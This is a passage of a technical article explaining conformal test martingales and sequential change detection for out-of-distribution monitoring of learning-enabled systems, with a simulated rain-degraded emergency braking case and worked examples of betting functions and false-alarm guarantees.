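# Conformal test martingales and sequential change detection for monitoring learning-enabled systems

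## The monitoring problem and the conformal p-value

A conformal test martingale is a statistical monitor for a stream of data. It compares each new observation with observations from normal operation and turns the comparison into a p-value, a number between 0 and 1 that is small when the observation looks strange. It then multiplies the evidence from successive p-values into a running product. A large product is evidence that the stream's behavior has changed.

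The method combines two older lines of work. Sequential change detection studies how to quickly detect that a process has changed, using data that arrive one item at a time. One of its standard procedures, CUSUM, dates from 1954. Conformal prediction, developed by the statistician Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators, measures how strange an observation is by its rank among others, so it needs no model of the data's distribution. According to *Testing randomness* (Vovk, 2019), all the online methods known at the time for testing whether observations keep arriving independently from one distribution used conformal martingales, and Microsoft was already using them in the time-series anomaly detector of its Azure cloud service. The method also suits learning-enabled components, which are parts of a physical system, such as a perception network or a learned controller, whose behaviour comes from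 training data.

### A braking system in the rain

In *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Cai and Koutsoukos (2020) built an emergency braking system in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Every twentieth of a second, a camera network estimates the distance to the nearest obstacle, and a learned controller turns that distance and the car's speed into a braking force. They trained the camera network on 8,160 images with the simulator's rain setting between 0 and 20 out of 100. Under those conditions the estimate was off by 0.56 m on average, which was accurate enough for a controller meant to stop 1 to 3 m short of the car ahead. When they raised the rain above 20, in the run they describe, the error climbed to almost 11 m and the car hit the one ahead.

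The rain in this simulation is only a visual effect. It did not affect the brakes or the road surface, so the failure came entirely from the camera network. The network's output gave no warning, because such a network returns a distance in metres for any image, and ordinary deep networks have no built-in way to estimate whether an image resembles their training data.

A runtime monitor is a separate mechanism that runs alongside the component. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a fault-tolerance mechanism that observes the component's inputs, outputs or internal values and triggers a protective action when it detects an anomaly. For the braking car, the monitor receives the camera image and perhaps the distance estimate, but not the true distance. After each frame, it either lets the system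 continue or raises an alarm. On an alarm, the car can switch to a different controller or to human supervision.

Because the true error is unavailable, monitors of this kind instead test whether the images still come from the distribution that produced the training images. An image from a different distribution is called out-of-distribution. A system is nominal while it behaves as it did in the training and calibration data, which here means a rain setting of at most 20. Dario and colleagues classify changing weather as a covariate shift, meaning that the input looks different but the content of the scene stays the same. They caution that an out-of-distribution label is at best a rough proxy for model error, because a network may be accurate on an unfamiliar image and wrong on a familiar one.

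*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a survey, calls for detecting both single unusual inputs and shifts that show only across many inputs. When rain gradually thickens, for example, each video frame differs little from the one before, and the early frames may not look alarming individually.

### From an image to a p-value

A camera image consists of many thousands of pixel values, but ranking requires one number. The nonconformity score reduces each observation to a single number, which is larger for stranger observations. A simple score is the average distance from the new image to its nearest neighbours in the training set. Cai and Koutsoukos rejected this score because the car would have to store the whole training set. In one of their two designs, they trained an extra network to map nominal images close to a single point and used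 the squared distance from that point as the score.

Nearly any function can serve as the score. A poor one makes the monitor slow to react, but the guarantee on false alarms still holds as long as the function treats the reference observations and the new observation alike. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) meets this condition in the usual way, by fitting the score on one part of the nominal data and computing the reference scores on another. Without the split, the reference scores would tend to be too low, because a fitted model usually gives lower scores to its training examples than to new ones, and ordinary new images would then look anomalous.

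The guarantee rests on exchangeability. A sequence of random observations $Z_1, \ldots, Z_n$ is exchangeable if its joint distribution stays the same under every reordering. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. So are draws without replacement from a finite collection and any mixture of exchangeable distributions, as Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) point out in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*. For example, if a coin toss decides which of two lenses a camera carries, and the camera then takes a hundred pictures that are independent given the lens, the pictures are dependent because the first gives information about the lens and hence about the rest. They are still exchangeable, because their order carries no information. Consecutive frames of a real drive are not exchangeable, because each closely resembles the last.

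The monitor compares each new score with a set of scores called the reference set. It either adds each score to this set after testing it or uses a set fixed before deployment, called a calibration set. The conformal p-value is the new score's rank in the reference set, expressed as a fraction.

For a growing set, let $s_1, \ldots, s_t$ be the scores up to and including the new one, $s_t$. Vovk defines

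$$p_t = \frac{\#\{i \le t : s_i > s_t\} + \theta_t\, \#\{i \le t : s_i = s_t\}}{t}$$

where $\#$ counts the members of a set and $\theta_t$ is a fresh random number, uniform between 0 and 1, that breaks ties. The new score always ties with itself, so the second count is at least one. For a fixed calibration set with scores $s_1, \ldots, s_n$ and a new score $s$, the usual formula is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i \le n : s_i \ge s\}}{n + 1}$$

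The 1s added to the numerator and denominator count the new score as a member of its own comparison group. For the same scores, the fixed version equals the random version with $\theta = 1$. Published formulas also differ in whether they count larger or smaller scores. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) and *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) give strange observations small scores, so they count the smaller scores. Under either convention, a small p-value indicates a strange observation.

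If the ten calibration scores are 0.8, 1.1, 1.3, 1.4, 1.7, 1.9, 2.2, 2.6, 3.1 and 4.0, and a new frame scores 2.9, then two calibration scores, 3.1 and 4.0, are at least as large. The p-value is therefore $p = (1+2)/(10+1) = 3/11$, or about 0.27, which is unremarkable. With random tie-breaking, it would fall between 2/11 and 3/11. Without random tie-breaking, a frame that scores above all ten gets $1/11$, or about 0.09, whether it scores 5.2 or 5,000, and a p-value of 0.05 requires at least nineteen calibration scores.

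Cai and Koutsoukos leave out the added ones and divide the plain count by $n$. The frame that scores 5.2 would then have a p-value of zero, and with ten calibration scores a nominal frame gets a zero with probability 1/11. Angelopoulos and colleagues make the same objection to permutation tests that omit the correction. The omission matters little for a single test against a large calibration set, but it can ruin a monitor that multiplies evidence, because common ways of converting p-values into evidence assign infinite evidence to a p-value of zero.

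### Why the p-value is uniform when nothing has changed

If the new score and the ten reference scores are exchangeable and no two are equal, the new score is equally likely to take any of the eleven places in the ranking. The p-value is $p = 1/11$ if the new score is the largest, $2/11$ if it is the second largest, and so on up to 1. Hence the probability that $p$ is at most $k/11$ is exactly $k/11$. The argument does not depend on the distribution of the scores or the quality of the network that produces them.

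For levels between these steps the test is slightly conservative. For example, a p-value of at most 0.25 can only be 1/11 or 2/11, which happens 18 percent of the time. Random tie-breaking makes the p-value exactly uniform between 0 and 1, because $\theta$ spreads the probability of each position evenly over an interval of width 1/11. It also handles real ties, since a block of $m$ equal scores shares an interval $m$ times as wide.

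The probability here averages over the calibration data as well as the new frame. Bates and colleagues stress that an engineer with one unlucky calibration set may repeatedly get p-values that are too small. For example, with nineteen independent calibration scores and a limit of 0.05, the monitor flags a frame only if it scores above all nineteen. With probability $0.9^{19}$, about 0.14, all nineteen come from the lower 90 percent of the nominal score distribution, and the monitor then flags more than one nominal frame in ten for as long as it runs. With the 2,040 calibration images that Cai and Koutsoukos collected, the same calculation gives a rate between about 4 and 6 percent in nearly all cases. The shared calibration set also makes the p-values of different frames dependent.

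### Why testing every frame fails

The obvious monitor raises an alarm whenever a frame's p-value is at most 0.05. The false alarm probability for one frame is at most 5 percent, but the braking system processes 20 frames a second, so on a nominal drive the monitor raises $20 \times 0.05 = 1$ false alarm a second on average. Cai and Koutsoukos show a nominal stop that took 7 seconds, or 140 frames. A per-frame test would raise about seven false alarms in such a stop, and if the frames were independent, fewer than one stop in a thousand would have none. Correlation between frames makes the alarms cluster but does not lower their average number, as long as each frame, taken alone, is still equally likely to take any rank among the calibration scores.

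Lowering the limit reduces false alarms only to a point, because a calibration set of 2,040 scores cannot yield a p-value below 1/2041. A monitor that alarms only at that minimum, on frames stranger than every calibration image, still raises a false alarm about every 100 seconds. To average one an hour, the engineer needs a limit of 1/72,000 and almost 72,000 calibration images. The test also misses moderate changes. Suppose heavier rain puts every p-value between 0.05 and 0.2, so that no frame falls below even the loose limit of 0.05. The probability that twenty independent nominal frames in a row all have p-values of at most 0.2 is about one in a hundred trillion. One second of video therefore contains overwhelming evidence of a change, but the per-frame test does not use it.

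P-values can also drop briefly during nominal driving, as when a speed-limit sign lowered them in one of Cai and Koutsoukos's runs. Hennhöfer and colleagues note that an isolated small p-value may reflect a passing anomaly, while a sustained run of them points to a change in the process itself. For large batches of tests, they recommend the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. This suits an analyst investigating a list of suspicious transactions, but it fits the braking car badly. While nothing has changed, every alarm is false, so the procedure limits the chance of raising any alarm at all.

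Two remedies remain, and both treat the episode as a whole. The first still compares each frame's score with a limit, but a stricter one. It uses earlier nominal episodes to build a threshold band, which sets the limit at each moment high enough that a new nominal episode stays below it throughout with a chosen probability. A single crossing raises the alarm. The second, which conformal test martingales use, accumulates evidence across frames, so that many mildly strange frames can together raise an alarm that none of them would justify alone.

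Under either remedy the designer trades false alarms against detection delay, the number of observations between the change and the alarm. Two common measures of false alarms are the probability that the monitor ever raises one while the system stays nominal and the average time until the first. In the braking case, the car covers about 1.3 m between frames at 97 km/h. Suppose that in heavy rain 40 percent of frames have p-values below 0.05 but only 2 percent reach the minimum of 1/2041. If frames are independent, the loose per-frame test raises an alarm after 2.5 frames on average, or 3 m, and the strict one after 50 frames, or 67 m, which is most of the distance to the obstacle.

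Recent monitors make the trade between false alarms and detection delay explicit. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) monitors the errors of a network that forecasts the paths of other road users, and seeks the shortest worst-case average delay subject to a constraint on the mean time to a false alarm. A stricter constraint generally lengthens the delay. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) monitors a learned function meant to certify that a system stays safe, and states the trade as bounds on the cumulative false-alarm probability at each step. For conformal p-values, Vovk and colleagues note that control of false alarms, which they call validity, holds automatically under exchangeability, whereas a short delay, which they call efficiency, depends on the designer's choice of score and of the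 rule that combines the p-values.

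## Conformal test martingales: accumulating evidence by betting

To accumulate evidence across frames, a monitor needs a rule for combining p-values and a guarantee that the result will rarely suggest a problem while the system is nominal. *Testing Exchangeability On-Line* (Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman, 2003) provides both through betting. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and, before each frame, bets against the next p-value being uniformly distributed. If the stream is exchangeable, the odds are fair and she is unlikely to become rich, so her wealth measures the evidence against exchangeability. *Testing Randomness Online* (Vovk, 2021) reviews the theory that grew out of this idea.

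### Why successive p-values are independent

For the game to be fair, the p-values must be independent as well as uniform. If one small p-value made another more likely even on a nominal drive, the gambler could profit from the pattern. With a growing reference set and random tie-breaking, exchangeable observations give p-values $p_1, p_2, \ldots$ that are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. *Plug-in martingales for testing exchangeability on-line* (Fedorova, Gammerman and colleagues, 2012) credits this theorem to the 2003 paper by Vovk and colleagues.

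The case of four frames with different scores shows why this holds. The second score can take either of two places among the first two, the third any of three among the first three, and the fourth any of four, which makes $2 \times 3 \times 4 = 24$ combinations. The four scores can also arrive in 24 different orders, and each order produces a different combination. Exchangeability makes the orders equally likely, so the combinations are equally likely too, and the places are therefore uniform and independent. Random tie-breaking then spreads each place evenly over its own interval.

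The general proof, which also covers ties and scores recomputed at every step, works backwards through the stream. Suppose we know the first $n$ observations as an unordered collection, together with everything that came later. By exchangeability, each member of the collection is equally likely to have been the $n$th observation, so $p_n$ is still uniform given this information. The same information determines all the later p-values, so $p_n$ is independent of them. This holds for every $n$.

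The reference set may start with a batch of calibration scores, as long as each new score is added to it after testing. If the set stays fixed, the argument fails because all the p-values depend on the same reference scores. Kuang and Xia (2026) work out the correction for a fixed set in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*.

### The rules of the game

The gambler places her bet by choosing a betting function $f$. For every possible p-value $u$, the number $f(u)$ is the factor by which her capital changes if that p-value comes up. The factors must be nonnegative, and they must average one over the interval from 0 to 1:

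$$\int_0^1 f(u)\,du = 1$$

She chooses the function $f_n$ before frame $n$. She may use the earlier p-values $p_1, \ldots, p_{n-1}$ in her choice, but not $p_n$. Starting from $S_0 = 1$, her capital after $n$ frames is

$$S_n = f_1(p_1)\, f_2(p_2) \cdots f_n(p_n)$$

This running product is the conformal test martingale. A martingale is a process whose expected next value, given its past, equals its current value. The proof that $S_n$ has this property takes one line:

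$$\mathbb{E}[S_n \mid p_1, \ldots, p_{n-1}] = S_{n-1} \int_0^1 f_n(u)\,du = S_{n-1}$$

The first equality holds because, by the theorem, the next p-value is uniform whatever the earlier ones were. The second follows from the rule that the factors average one. Because no factor is negative, the gambler's wealth can fall to zero but no lower.

The gambler may look at past p-values but must not look at the past observations themselves. Suppose that each observation is the toss of a coin with an unknown probability $q$ of heads, and that she bets directly on the next toss, multiplying her capital by $a$ for heads and $b$ for tails. The bet must be fair for every coin, so $qa + (1-q)b = 1$ for every $q$. This forces $a = b = 1$, so her capital never changes. Vovk notes that, in general, any process that is a martingale for every exchangeable distribution, relative to the full record of observations,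 almost surely stays at its starting value. She can bet on conformal p-values because, given only the past p-values, the next one is uniform for every coin. An engineer who adjusts the betting function after looking at the raw images therefore loses the guarantee.

### Ville's inequality

The false-alarm guarantee comes from an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939. For any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, it limits the probability that the capital ever reaches $1/\alpha$.

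Let $\tau$ be the first frame at which the capital reaches $1/\alpha$. Suppose the gambler stops betting at that moment, which amounts to choosing $f = 1$ for every later frame. This is a permitted strategy like any other, so her expected capital after any number $n$ of frames is still one. If she has reached the target by frame $n$, she holds at least $1/\alpha$. If she has not, she holds at least zero. Therefore

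$$1 = \mathbb{E}\big[S_{\min(\tau, n)}\big] \ge \frac{1}{\alpha}\, \mathbb{P}(\tau \le n)$$

and so $\mathbb{P}(\tau \le n) \le \alpha$. The bound is the same for every $n$. Letting $n$ grow without limit gives the result: while the stream is exchangeable, the probability that the capital ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$.

To keep the probability of a false alarm at or below 1 percent, the monitor raises its alarm when the capital reaches 100. This bound covers the monitor's whole life, whether that is one braking maneuver or a year of driving. It also holds if an engineer checks the capital after every frame and stops whenever she likes, which statisticians call anytime validity. The CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts statistics use the same capital, but they bound the average time to a false alarm instead of the probability of one over the monitor's life.

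A monitor can also be used without a fixed threshold. Vovk suggests interpreting the capital on the statistician Harold Jeffreys's scale. A value between 1 and about 3.2 is hardly worth mentioning. Above that, the evidence against exchangeability is substantial up to 10, strong up to about 32, very strong up to 100, and decisive beyond 100. A value below 1 supports exchangeability on this scale, but this reading is safe only if the bet could have increased the capital under the change in question.

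### Betting on small p-values

Since strange frames have small p-values, the natural bet pays most for small ones. The power bet does this with a single formula, $f(p) = \kappa p^{\kappa - 1}$, where the exponent $\kappa$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer fixes in advance. With $\kappa = 0.5$ it becomes

$$f(p) = 0.5\, p^{-0.5}$$

A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the capital by $0.5 \times 10 = 5$. A p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 1 halves it. Three p-values of 0.01 in a row bring the capital to $5 \times 5 \times 5 = 125$, which crosses the 1 percent threshold of 100.

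Ordinary frames between the strange ones can prevent the alarm. If a p-value of 0.5 follows each of the first two strange frames, the capital goes from 5 to 3.5, then to 17.7, 12.5 and finally 62.5, which is below the threshold.

The power bet handles moderate rain, in which every p-value lies between 0.05 and 0.2. If the p-values are spread evenly over that range, then in a typical run the capital grows by a factor of about 1.46 per frame and reaches 100 after about twelve frames, or 0.6 seconds of video.

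A power bet uses only the current p-value, and over a long run the capital grows only if the p-values are small on the whole. For $\kappa = 0.5$, their geometric mean must fall below 0.25, whereas uniform p-values have a geometric mean of about 0.37. On nominal data the capital therefore shrinks by about 18 percent a frame in the typical run, while rare runs with large gains keep the average at one. It shrinks faster if the p-values gather near 1 or near the middle of the range. Fedorova and colleagues identify this as the bet's main weakness, because p-values that concentrate anywhere except near zero may be far from uniform without making the capital grow.

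The exponent also matters. A small $\kappa$ pays very well for tiny p-values and charges heavily for everything else, while a $\kappa$ near 1 makes timid bets. The designer seldom knows in advance which one will suit the change. The simple mixture avoids the choice by dividing the initial capital evenly over all exponents between 0 and 1 and letting each share grow or shrink by itself:

$$S_n = \int_0^1 \prod_{i=1}^n \kappa\, p_i^{\kappa - 1}\, d\kappa$$

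After three p-values of 0.01, the mixture's value is about 165, compared with 125 for the exponent 0.5. The best single exponent for those data, about 0.22, would have given 510, but it can't be known before seeing the data.

Mixing bets is valid because an average of fair games on the same p-values is itself a fair game. Running several bets and reporting only the one that grew most invalidates the guarantee. An engineer who watches several martingales separately has to add up their error probabilities. Vovk and colleagues ran three martingales on different splits of their training data and considered raising an alarm when any one passed 100, so their bound on the probability of a false alarm was 3 percent.

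Vovk reports results for such bets on a standard set of 9,298 handwritten digits that the US Postal Service gathered from zip codes. Researchers know that the digits are not in random order. The simple mixture ended with a capital of about $2.2 \times 10^{10}$. A more elaborate version, which lets the exponent change over time and can skip bets, ended with $4.7 \times 10^{18}$. When he shuffled the digits, which makes them exchangeable, the elaborate version ended with 0.014.

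### Bets that are linear in the p-value

The Simple Jumper bets on either end of the range. Vovk and colleagues build it from three betting functions,

$$f_\varepsilon(p) = 1 + \varepsilon\,(p - 0.5), \qquad \varepsilon \in \{-1, 0, 1\}$$

The function with $\varepsilon = -1$ pays for small p-values, the one with $\varepsilon = 1$ pays for large ones, and the one with $\varepsilon = 0$ does not bet. The gambler splits her money equally among three accounts, one for each function. Before every frame, she takes 1 percent out of each account and divides the combined amount equally among the three. Each account is then multiplied by its function's value at the frame's p-value, and her capital is the total of the three accounts.

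The Simple Jumper's account balances depend on past p-values. If small p-values have been common, most of the money is in the account with $\varepsilon = -1$, so the next bet is also on small p-values. The redistribution keeps some money in the other accounts, so the bet can reverse if the p-values later become large. The capital grows when the average p-value moves away from one half in either direction and stays there for a while.

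Its bets are cautious. An account gains at most 50 percent on a frame, and the first p-value never changes the total, because the accounts still hold equal sums and their gains and losses cancel. The total needs fifteen p-values of 0.01 to reach 100, compared with three for the power bet. But it loses less on nominal data, where the account that bets on small p-values typically loses about 4 percent a frame.

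Instead of spreading money over fixed slopes, one can learn a single slope from the data. Kuang and Xia do this with Online Newton Step, an algorithm from online optimization. For a linear bet, write $x_t = p_t - 0.5$. The capital at frame $t$ changes by the factor $1 + \lambda_t x_t$, and the slope starts at $\lambda_1 = 0$, so the first bet is again no bet. After each frame the algorithm computes how much a slightly larger slope would have raised the logarithm of the capital,

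$$g_t = \frac{x_t}{1 + \lambda_t x_t}$$

and moves the slope in that direction:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \frac{c\, g_t}{1 + g_1^2 + \cdots + g_t^2}$$

Here $c$ is a constant. The denominator grows over time, which makes the steps smaller. Whenever the slope leaves an allowed interval, the algorithm brings it back inside, so no single frame can wipe out the capital. Kuang and Xia prove that, for their own process, the logarithm of the capital trails the logarithm achieved by the best fixed slope in hindsight by at most a term that grows like the logarithm of the number of frames.

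The range allowed for the slope of the bet limits how fast the capital can grow. In the version that Kuang and Xia run on ordinary conformal p-values, the slope stays between $-0.5$ and $0.5$. A single p-value of 0.01 pushes it to $-0.5$, but each further p-value of 0.01 then raises the capital by only 24.5 percent, so the capital first passes 100 at the 23rd such p-value. As with the Simple Jumper, the capital grows when the average p-value settles above or below one half.

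### The blind spot

If the average stays at one half, no linear bet can work. Let $\lambda$ be any slope that the gambler chooses before the frame. Her expected factor is

$$\mathbb{E}[1 + \lambda(p - 0.5)] = 1 + \lambda\,(\mathbb{E}[p] - 0.5)$$

When $\mathbb{E}[p] = 0.5$, this equals one for every $\lambda$, including slopes she learned from the past. If the mean of each p-value given the earlier ones stays at one half, her capital remains a martingale after the change, and Ville's inequality still applies. The probability that she ever reaches $1/\alpha$ and detects the change is then at most $\alpha$, the same bound that holds for a false alarm when nothing has changed.

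Such changes are common. Suppose a monitor scores the signed error of a distance estimate, nominal errors are symmetric around zero, and a fault doubles their spread without moving the center. Errors of $+3$ m and $-3$ m remain equally likely, and their p-values are symmetric around one half, say 0.02 and 0.98, so the average p-value is still one half. The p-values now cluster near 0 and 1, which is far from uniform, but the linear bet loses as much at one end as it gains at the other. With $\lambda = -1$, the pair 0.02 and 0.98 multiplies the capital by $1.48 \times 0.52 = 0.77$.

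Kuang and Xia tested this in simulation. They drew 1,000 calibration values from a standard normal distribution and then a stream from one of three distributions, all symmetric around the same center. One was a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5. The other two, a Laplace distribution and a rescaled Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, had the same variance as the calibration data but heavier tails. The change began at the first observation, and the false-alarm level was 5 percent.

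The experiment included three monitors with linear bets: an ordinary conformal test martingale and two variants for a fixed calibration set. After 1,000 observations, all three had a detection probability near zero on all three streams. A fourth monitor differed from one of these only in replacing $p - 0.5$ with $|2p - 1| - 0.5$, which is large at both ends of the range and small in the middle. Its detection probability was near one, so the failure can be attributed to the shape of the bet rather than to a shortage of data. This was a simulation with one-dimensional scores and 1,000 calibration values, and it does not show how often learning-enabled systems change so symmetrically.

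A monitor can guard against the blind spot with little loss of sensitivity to other changes. Kuang and Xia's fifth monitor put half its capital on the linear bet and half on the dispersion bet, so it always held at least half of what the better bet would have earned alone. It detected the symmetric changes with probability near one. When the center of the distribution moved by one standard deviation, it needed 27 observations to reach a detection probability of 80 percent, compared with 24 for the linear bet alone.

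Another remedy is to change the score from the signed error to the absolute error. A wider scatter then raises the scores and lowers the p-values, so a linear bet can profit. But the absolute error discards the direction of the error. Vovk and colleagues trained models to predict the quality of white wines from chemical measurements and then applied them to red wines, using a Simple Jumper to monitor the errors. For a random forest, the median alarm at threshold 100 came after 70 red wines with the signed error and after 222 with the absolute error.

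### Bets on the shape of the distribution

The Legendre jumper extends the Simple Jumper to changes in spread and shape. Hallberg Szabadváry (2026), in *Betting on Moments*, starts from the observation that the linear bet uses the first of a sequence of functions, the shifted Legendre polynomials. The first two are

$$P_1(p) = 2p - 1, \qquad P_2(p) = 6p^2 - 6p + 1$$

Each polynomial averages zero over the interval from 0 to 1 and stays between $-1$ and 1, so $1 + \varepsilon P_k(p)$ is a valid betting function for every degree $k$ and every $\varepsilon$ between $-1$ and 1. The jumper keeps five accounts, with $\varepsilon$ equal to $-1/2$, $-1/4$, 0, $1/4$ and $1/2$, and, like the Simple Jumper, redistributes a little money among them before each frame.

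The degree determines which departure from uniformity makes the capital grow. At degree 1 the bet responds to the average p-value. At degree 2, when the average is one half, the expected value of $P_2(p)$ is $6\,\mathrm{Var}(p) - 1/2$, which is zero exactly when the variance is $1/12$, as it is for a uniform variable. A higher variance favors accounts with positive $\varepsilon$, and a lower variance favors accounts with negative $\varepsilon$. Degree 3 responds to skewness, and degree 4 to the weight of the tails relative to the middle.

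The factors for a few p-values show how differently the bets respond.

| Bet | $p = 0.01$ | $p = 0.25$ | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0.75$ | $p = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power, $\kappa = 0.5$ | 5.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Linear, slope $-1$ | 1.49 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Legendre degree 2, $\varepsilon = 1/2$ | 1.47 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 1.47 |

After p-values of 0.01 and then 0.99, the linear bet has 0.76 times its stake, the degree 2 bet 2.16 times and the power bet 2.51 times. The power bet gains so much from low p-values that it has some ability to detect a wider scatter, but it cannot detect p-values that bunch in the middle. A degree 2 bet can profit from bunching through its negative accounts, but it cannot detect a simple tilt, in which the density of the p-values rises or falls along a straight line.

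In Hallberg Szabadváry's illustration, the p-values come from a Beta(0.3, 0.3) distribution, which has mean one half and much of its mass near 0 and 1. The capital of the degree 1 jumper falls while that of the degree 2 jumper grows exponentially. The paper describes this as a drop in variance, but the variance is 0.156, nearly twice that of the uniform distribution. The comparison is unaffected, because the degree 2 jumper holds accounts for both increases and decreases in variance.

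A designer can cover several degrees at once by multiplying their factors, but the number of accounts grows quickly. With five settings for each of four degrees, the money is split among 625 accounts, and the account that suits a new change receives only a tiny share of each redistribution. Hallberg Szabadváry instead runs a separate jumper for each degree and uses only their average settings to place one combined bet. For three degrees, this takes 15 accounts instead of 125. A correction keeps the combined bet's average at one, so it remains fair.

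On the same wine data, now ordered red then white, the degree 1 jumper ended with capital near $10^{39}$ and the degree 2 jumper near $10^{10}$. The version that needs less computation, with degrees 1 and 2 together, reached almost $10^{50}$. These figures overstate the practical advantage of combining degrees, because a monitor with a threshold of 100 raises its alarm long before the capital gets that high. In a separate experiment on the retraining problem of Vovk and colleagues, the median alarm at threshold 100 came after 83 red wines with degrees 1 and 2 and after 86 with degree 1 alone. At a threshold of one million, the medians were 141 and 165. The extra degrees also lose more capital when nothing changes. On shuffled wines, the product of three degrees ended near $10^{-18}$, against $10^{-8}$ for degree 1. Hallberg Szabadváry recommends averaging over several redistribution rates,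 including 100 percent. The jumper with that rate keeps its capital constant, so the average over the five rates can never fall below one fifth of the starting capital.

### Learning the betting function

If the gambler knew the density $\rho$ of the p-values after the change, the best betting function would be $\rho$ itself. A betting function $f$ raises the logarithm of the capital by $\int_0^1 \rho(p) \log f(p)\,dp$ per frame on average. This falls short of the average for $f = \rho$ by $\int_0^1 \rho \log(\rho/f)\,dp$, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are and is never negative. In the moderate rain, with p-values spread evenly between 0.05 and 0.2, the best bet multiplies the capital by 6.67 when the p-value is inside that range and by zero when it is outside. The capital reaches 100 in three frames, where the power bet took about twelve, but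 a single p-value outside the range reduces it to zero permanently.

Vovk approximates the best bet with a histogram. He divides the interval from 0 to 1 into $B$ bins and places $C$ imaginary p-values in each at the start. Before frame $n$, if bin $i$ holds $n_i$ of the past p-values, the factor for landing in that bin is

$$f_n = \frac{C + n_i}{C + (n-1)/B}$$

With $B = C = 10$, suppose that 40 of the first 100 p-values fell below 0.1 and none fell between 0.6 and 0.7. The next p-value then multiplies the capital by $50/20 = 2.5$ if it falls below 0.1 and by $10/20 = 0.5$ if it falls between 0.6 and 0.7. The imaginary p-values ensure that no factor is zero.

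Vovk tried this on 740 absences that a Brazilian courier company recorded between 2007 and 2010. The histogram of p-values rose from left to right, so large p-values were too common. A power bet loses capital on such data, but the histogram bet ended with a capital of 100.5. On the same records in shuffled order, it ended at 0.008. None of the versions he tried detected the departure from exchangeability before the 650th record. He also made several choices in the analysis, such as which attributes of the employees to use, and some other choices gave a far larger capital.

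Fedorova and colleagues use a smooth estimate of the density instead of a histogram, and call the result a plug-in martingale. Ordinary smoothing underestimates the density near 0 and 1, where the p-values stop abruptly, so they add mirror images of the p-values beyond both ends before smoothing. They also prove that if the distribution of the p-values settles down to a positive continuous density and the estimates converge to it, then the logarithm of the plug-in martingale grows in the long run at least as fast per frame as that of a martingale using any fixed positive continuous betting function.

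The theorem concerns the long run, and learning how to bet loses some capital in the short run. On the postal digits, where the main departure from uniformity was an excess of small p-values, the plug-in martingale ended at $3.9 \times 10^8$ and the simple mixture at $2.0 \times 10^{10}$. On satellite images, Fedorova and colleagues found that the older bets were inadequate and the more flexible plug-in bet was necessary.

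Learned densities also miss some patterns, because they are useful only if future p-values are distributed like past ones. If the p-values were low in one stretch and high in the next, the histogram of the whole record would be nearly flat and the gambler would hardly bet. The same would happen if low and high p-values strictly alternated, although it would be easy to predict from each p-value whether the next would be low or high.

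Hallberg Szabadváry released the Legendre jumpers in the Python package online-cp, starting with version 0.3.0. Tests of the same family are available in two other Python packages, the anomaly detection package nonconform, by Hennhöfer and colleagues, and MAPIE, a general library for conformal prediction. An implementation should add the logarithms of the factors rather than multiply the factors, because on long streams the capital can become too large or too small for a computer to represent.

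### What an alarm means

When the capital passes 100, either the stream is not exchangeable or an event with a probability of at most 1 percent has occurred. The alarm does not identify the cause. Heavier rain, a dirty lens, slow sensor drift and a change in road type would all violate exchangeability, as would a normal drive whose consecutive frames resemble one another.

The monitor itself can also be the cause. Vovk points out that some fast implementations of a nearest-neighbor score assume the distance between two images is the same in both directions. A popular distance for handwritten digits is not symmetric, so with these implementations the p-values lose their guarantee even on exchangeable data. He avoided the problem by averaging the distances in the two directions.

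The changes a monitor can detect also depend on the score. In the wine experiments of Vovk and colleagues, the fastest alarms came from a score that measured the chemical distance from a wine to the nearest training wine and did not use the wine's quality. The median alarm at threshold 100 came after only 29 red wines. These alarms were evidence that red wines differ chemically from white ones, whether or not the model's predictions had become worse.

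The account balances give a limited diagnosis. If most of the Simple Jumper's money is in the account with $\varepsilon = -1$, the recent p-values have been small, meaning the frames have been strange. If most of it is in the account with $\varepsilon = 1$, the p-values have been large, meaning the frames have been more ordinary than expected, as they might be if a camera kept sending the same unremarkable image. The balances describe only the p-values, so an engineer still has to inspect the system to find the cause.

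## Limiting false alarms: the chance of ever raising one, or the average time between them

A monitor that raises its alarm when the capital reaches 100 takes longer to detect a change the longer the system has been nominal, because the capital shrinks on nominal data. Vovk and colleagues ran the Simple Jumper on 100,000 simulated nominal streams of a million p-values each. The median final capital was $10^{-1720}$, a loss of about 0.4 percent per observation. At that rate, an hour of nominal driving at 20 frames a second reduces the capital to about $10^{-124}$. If heavy rain then starts, the capital needs about 36 seconds to reach 100, even if it grows by 50 percent a frame, the most the Simple Jumper can gain.

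Vovk recounts that the mathematicians Andrei Kolmogorov and Albert Shiryaev rejected this kind of alarm rule in 1959 or soon afterwards, after talking to the radar pioneer Yurii Kobzarev. They turned to rules that may raise repeated false alarms if they are rare enough. Which kind of rule to choose depends on how one measures false alarms.

### Two measures that exclude each other

Let $T$ be the frame of the first alarm, with $T = \infty$ if the monitor never raises one. The two measures below assume that the system stays nominal forever. The probability of false alarm, $\mathbb{P}(T < \infty)$, is the chance that the monitor ever raises an alarm. By Ville's inequality, the capital rule with threshold 100 keeps this probability at or below 1 percent. The average run length, $\mathbb{E}[T]$, is the expected time to the first alarm.

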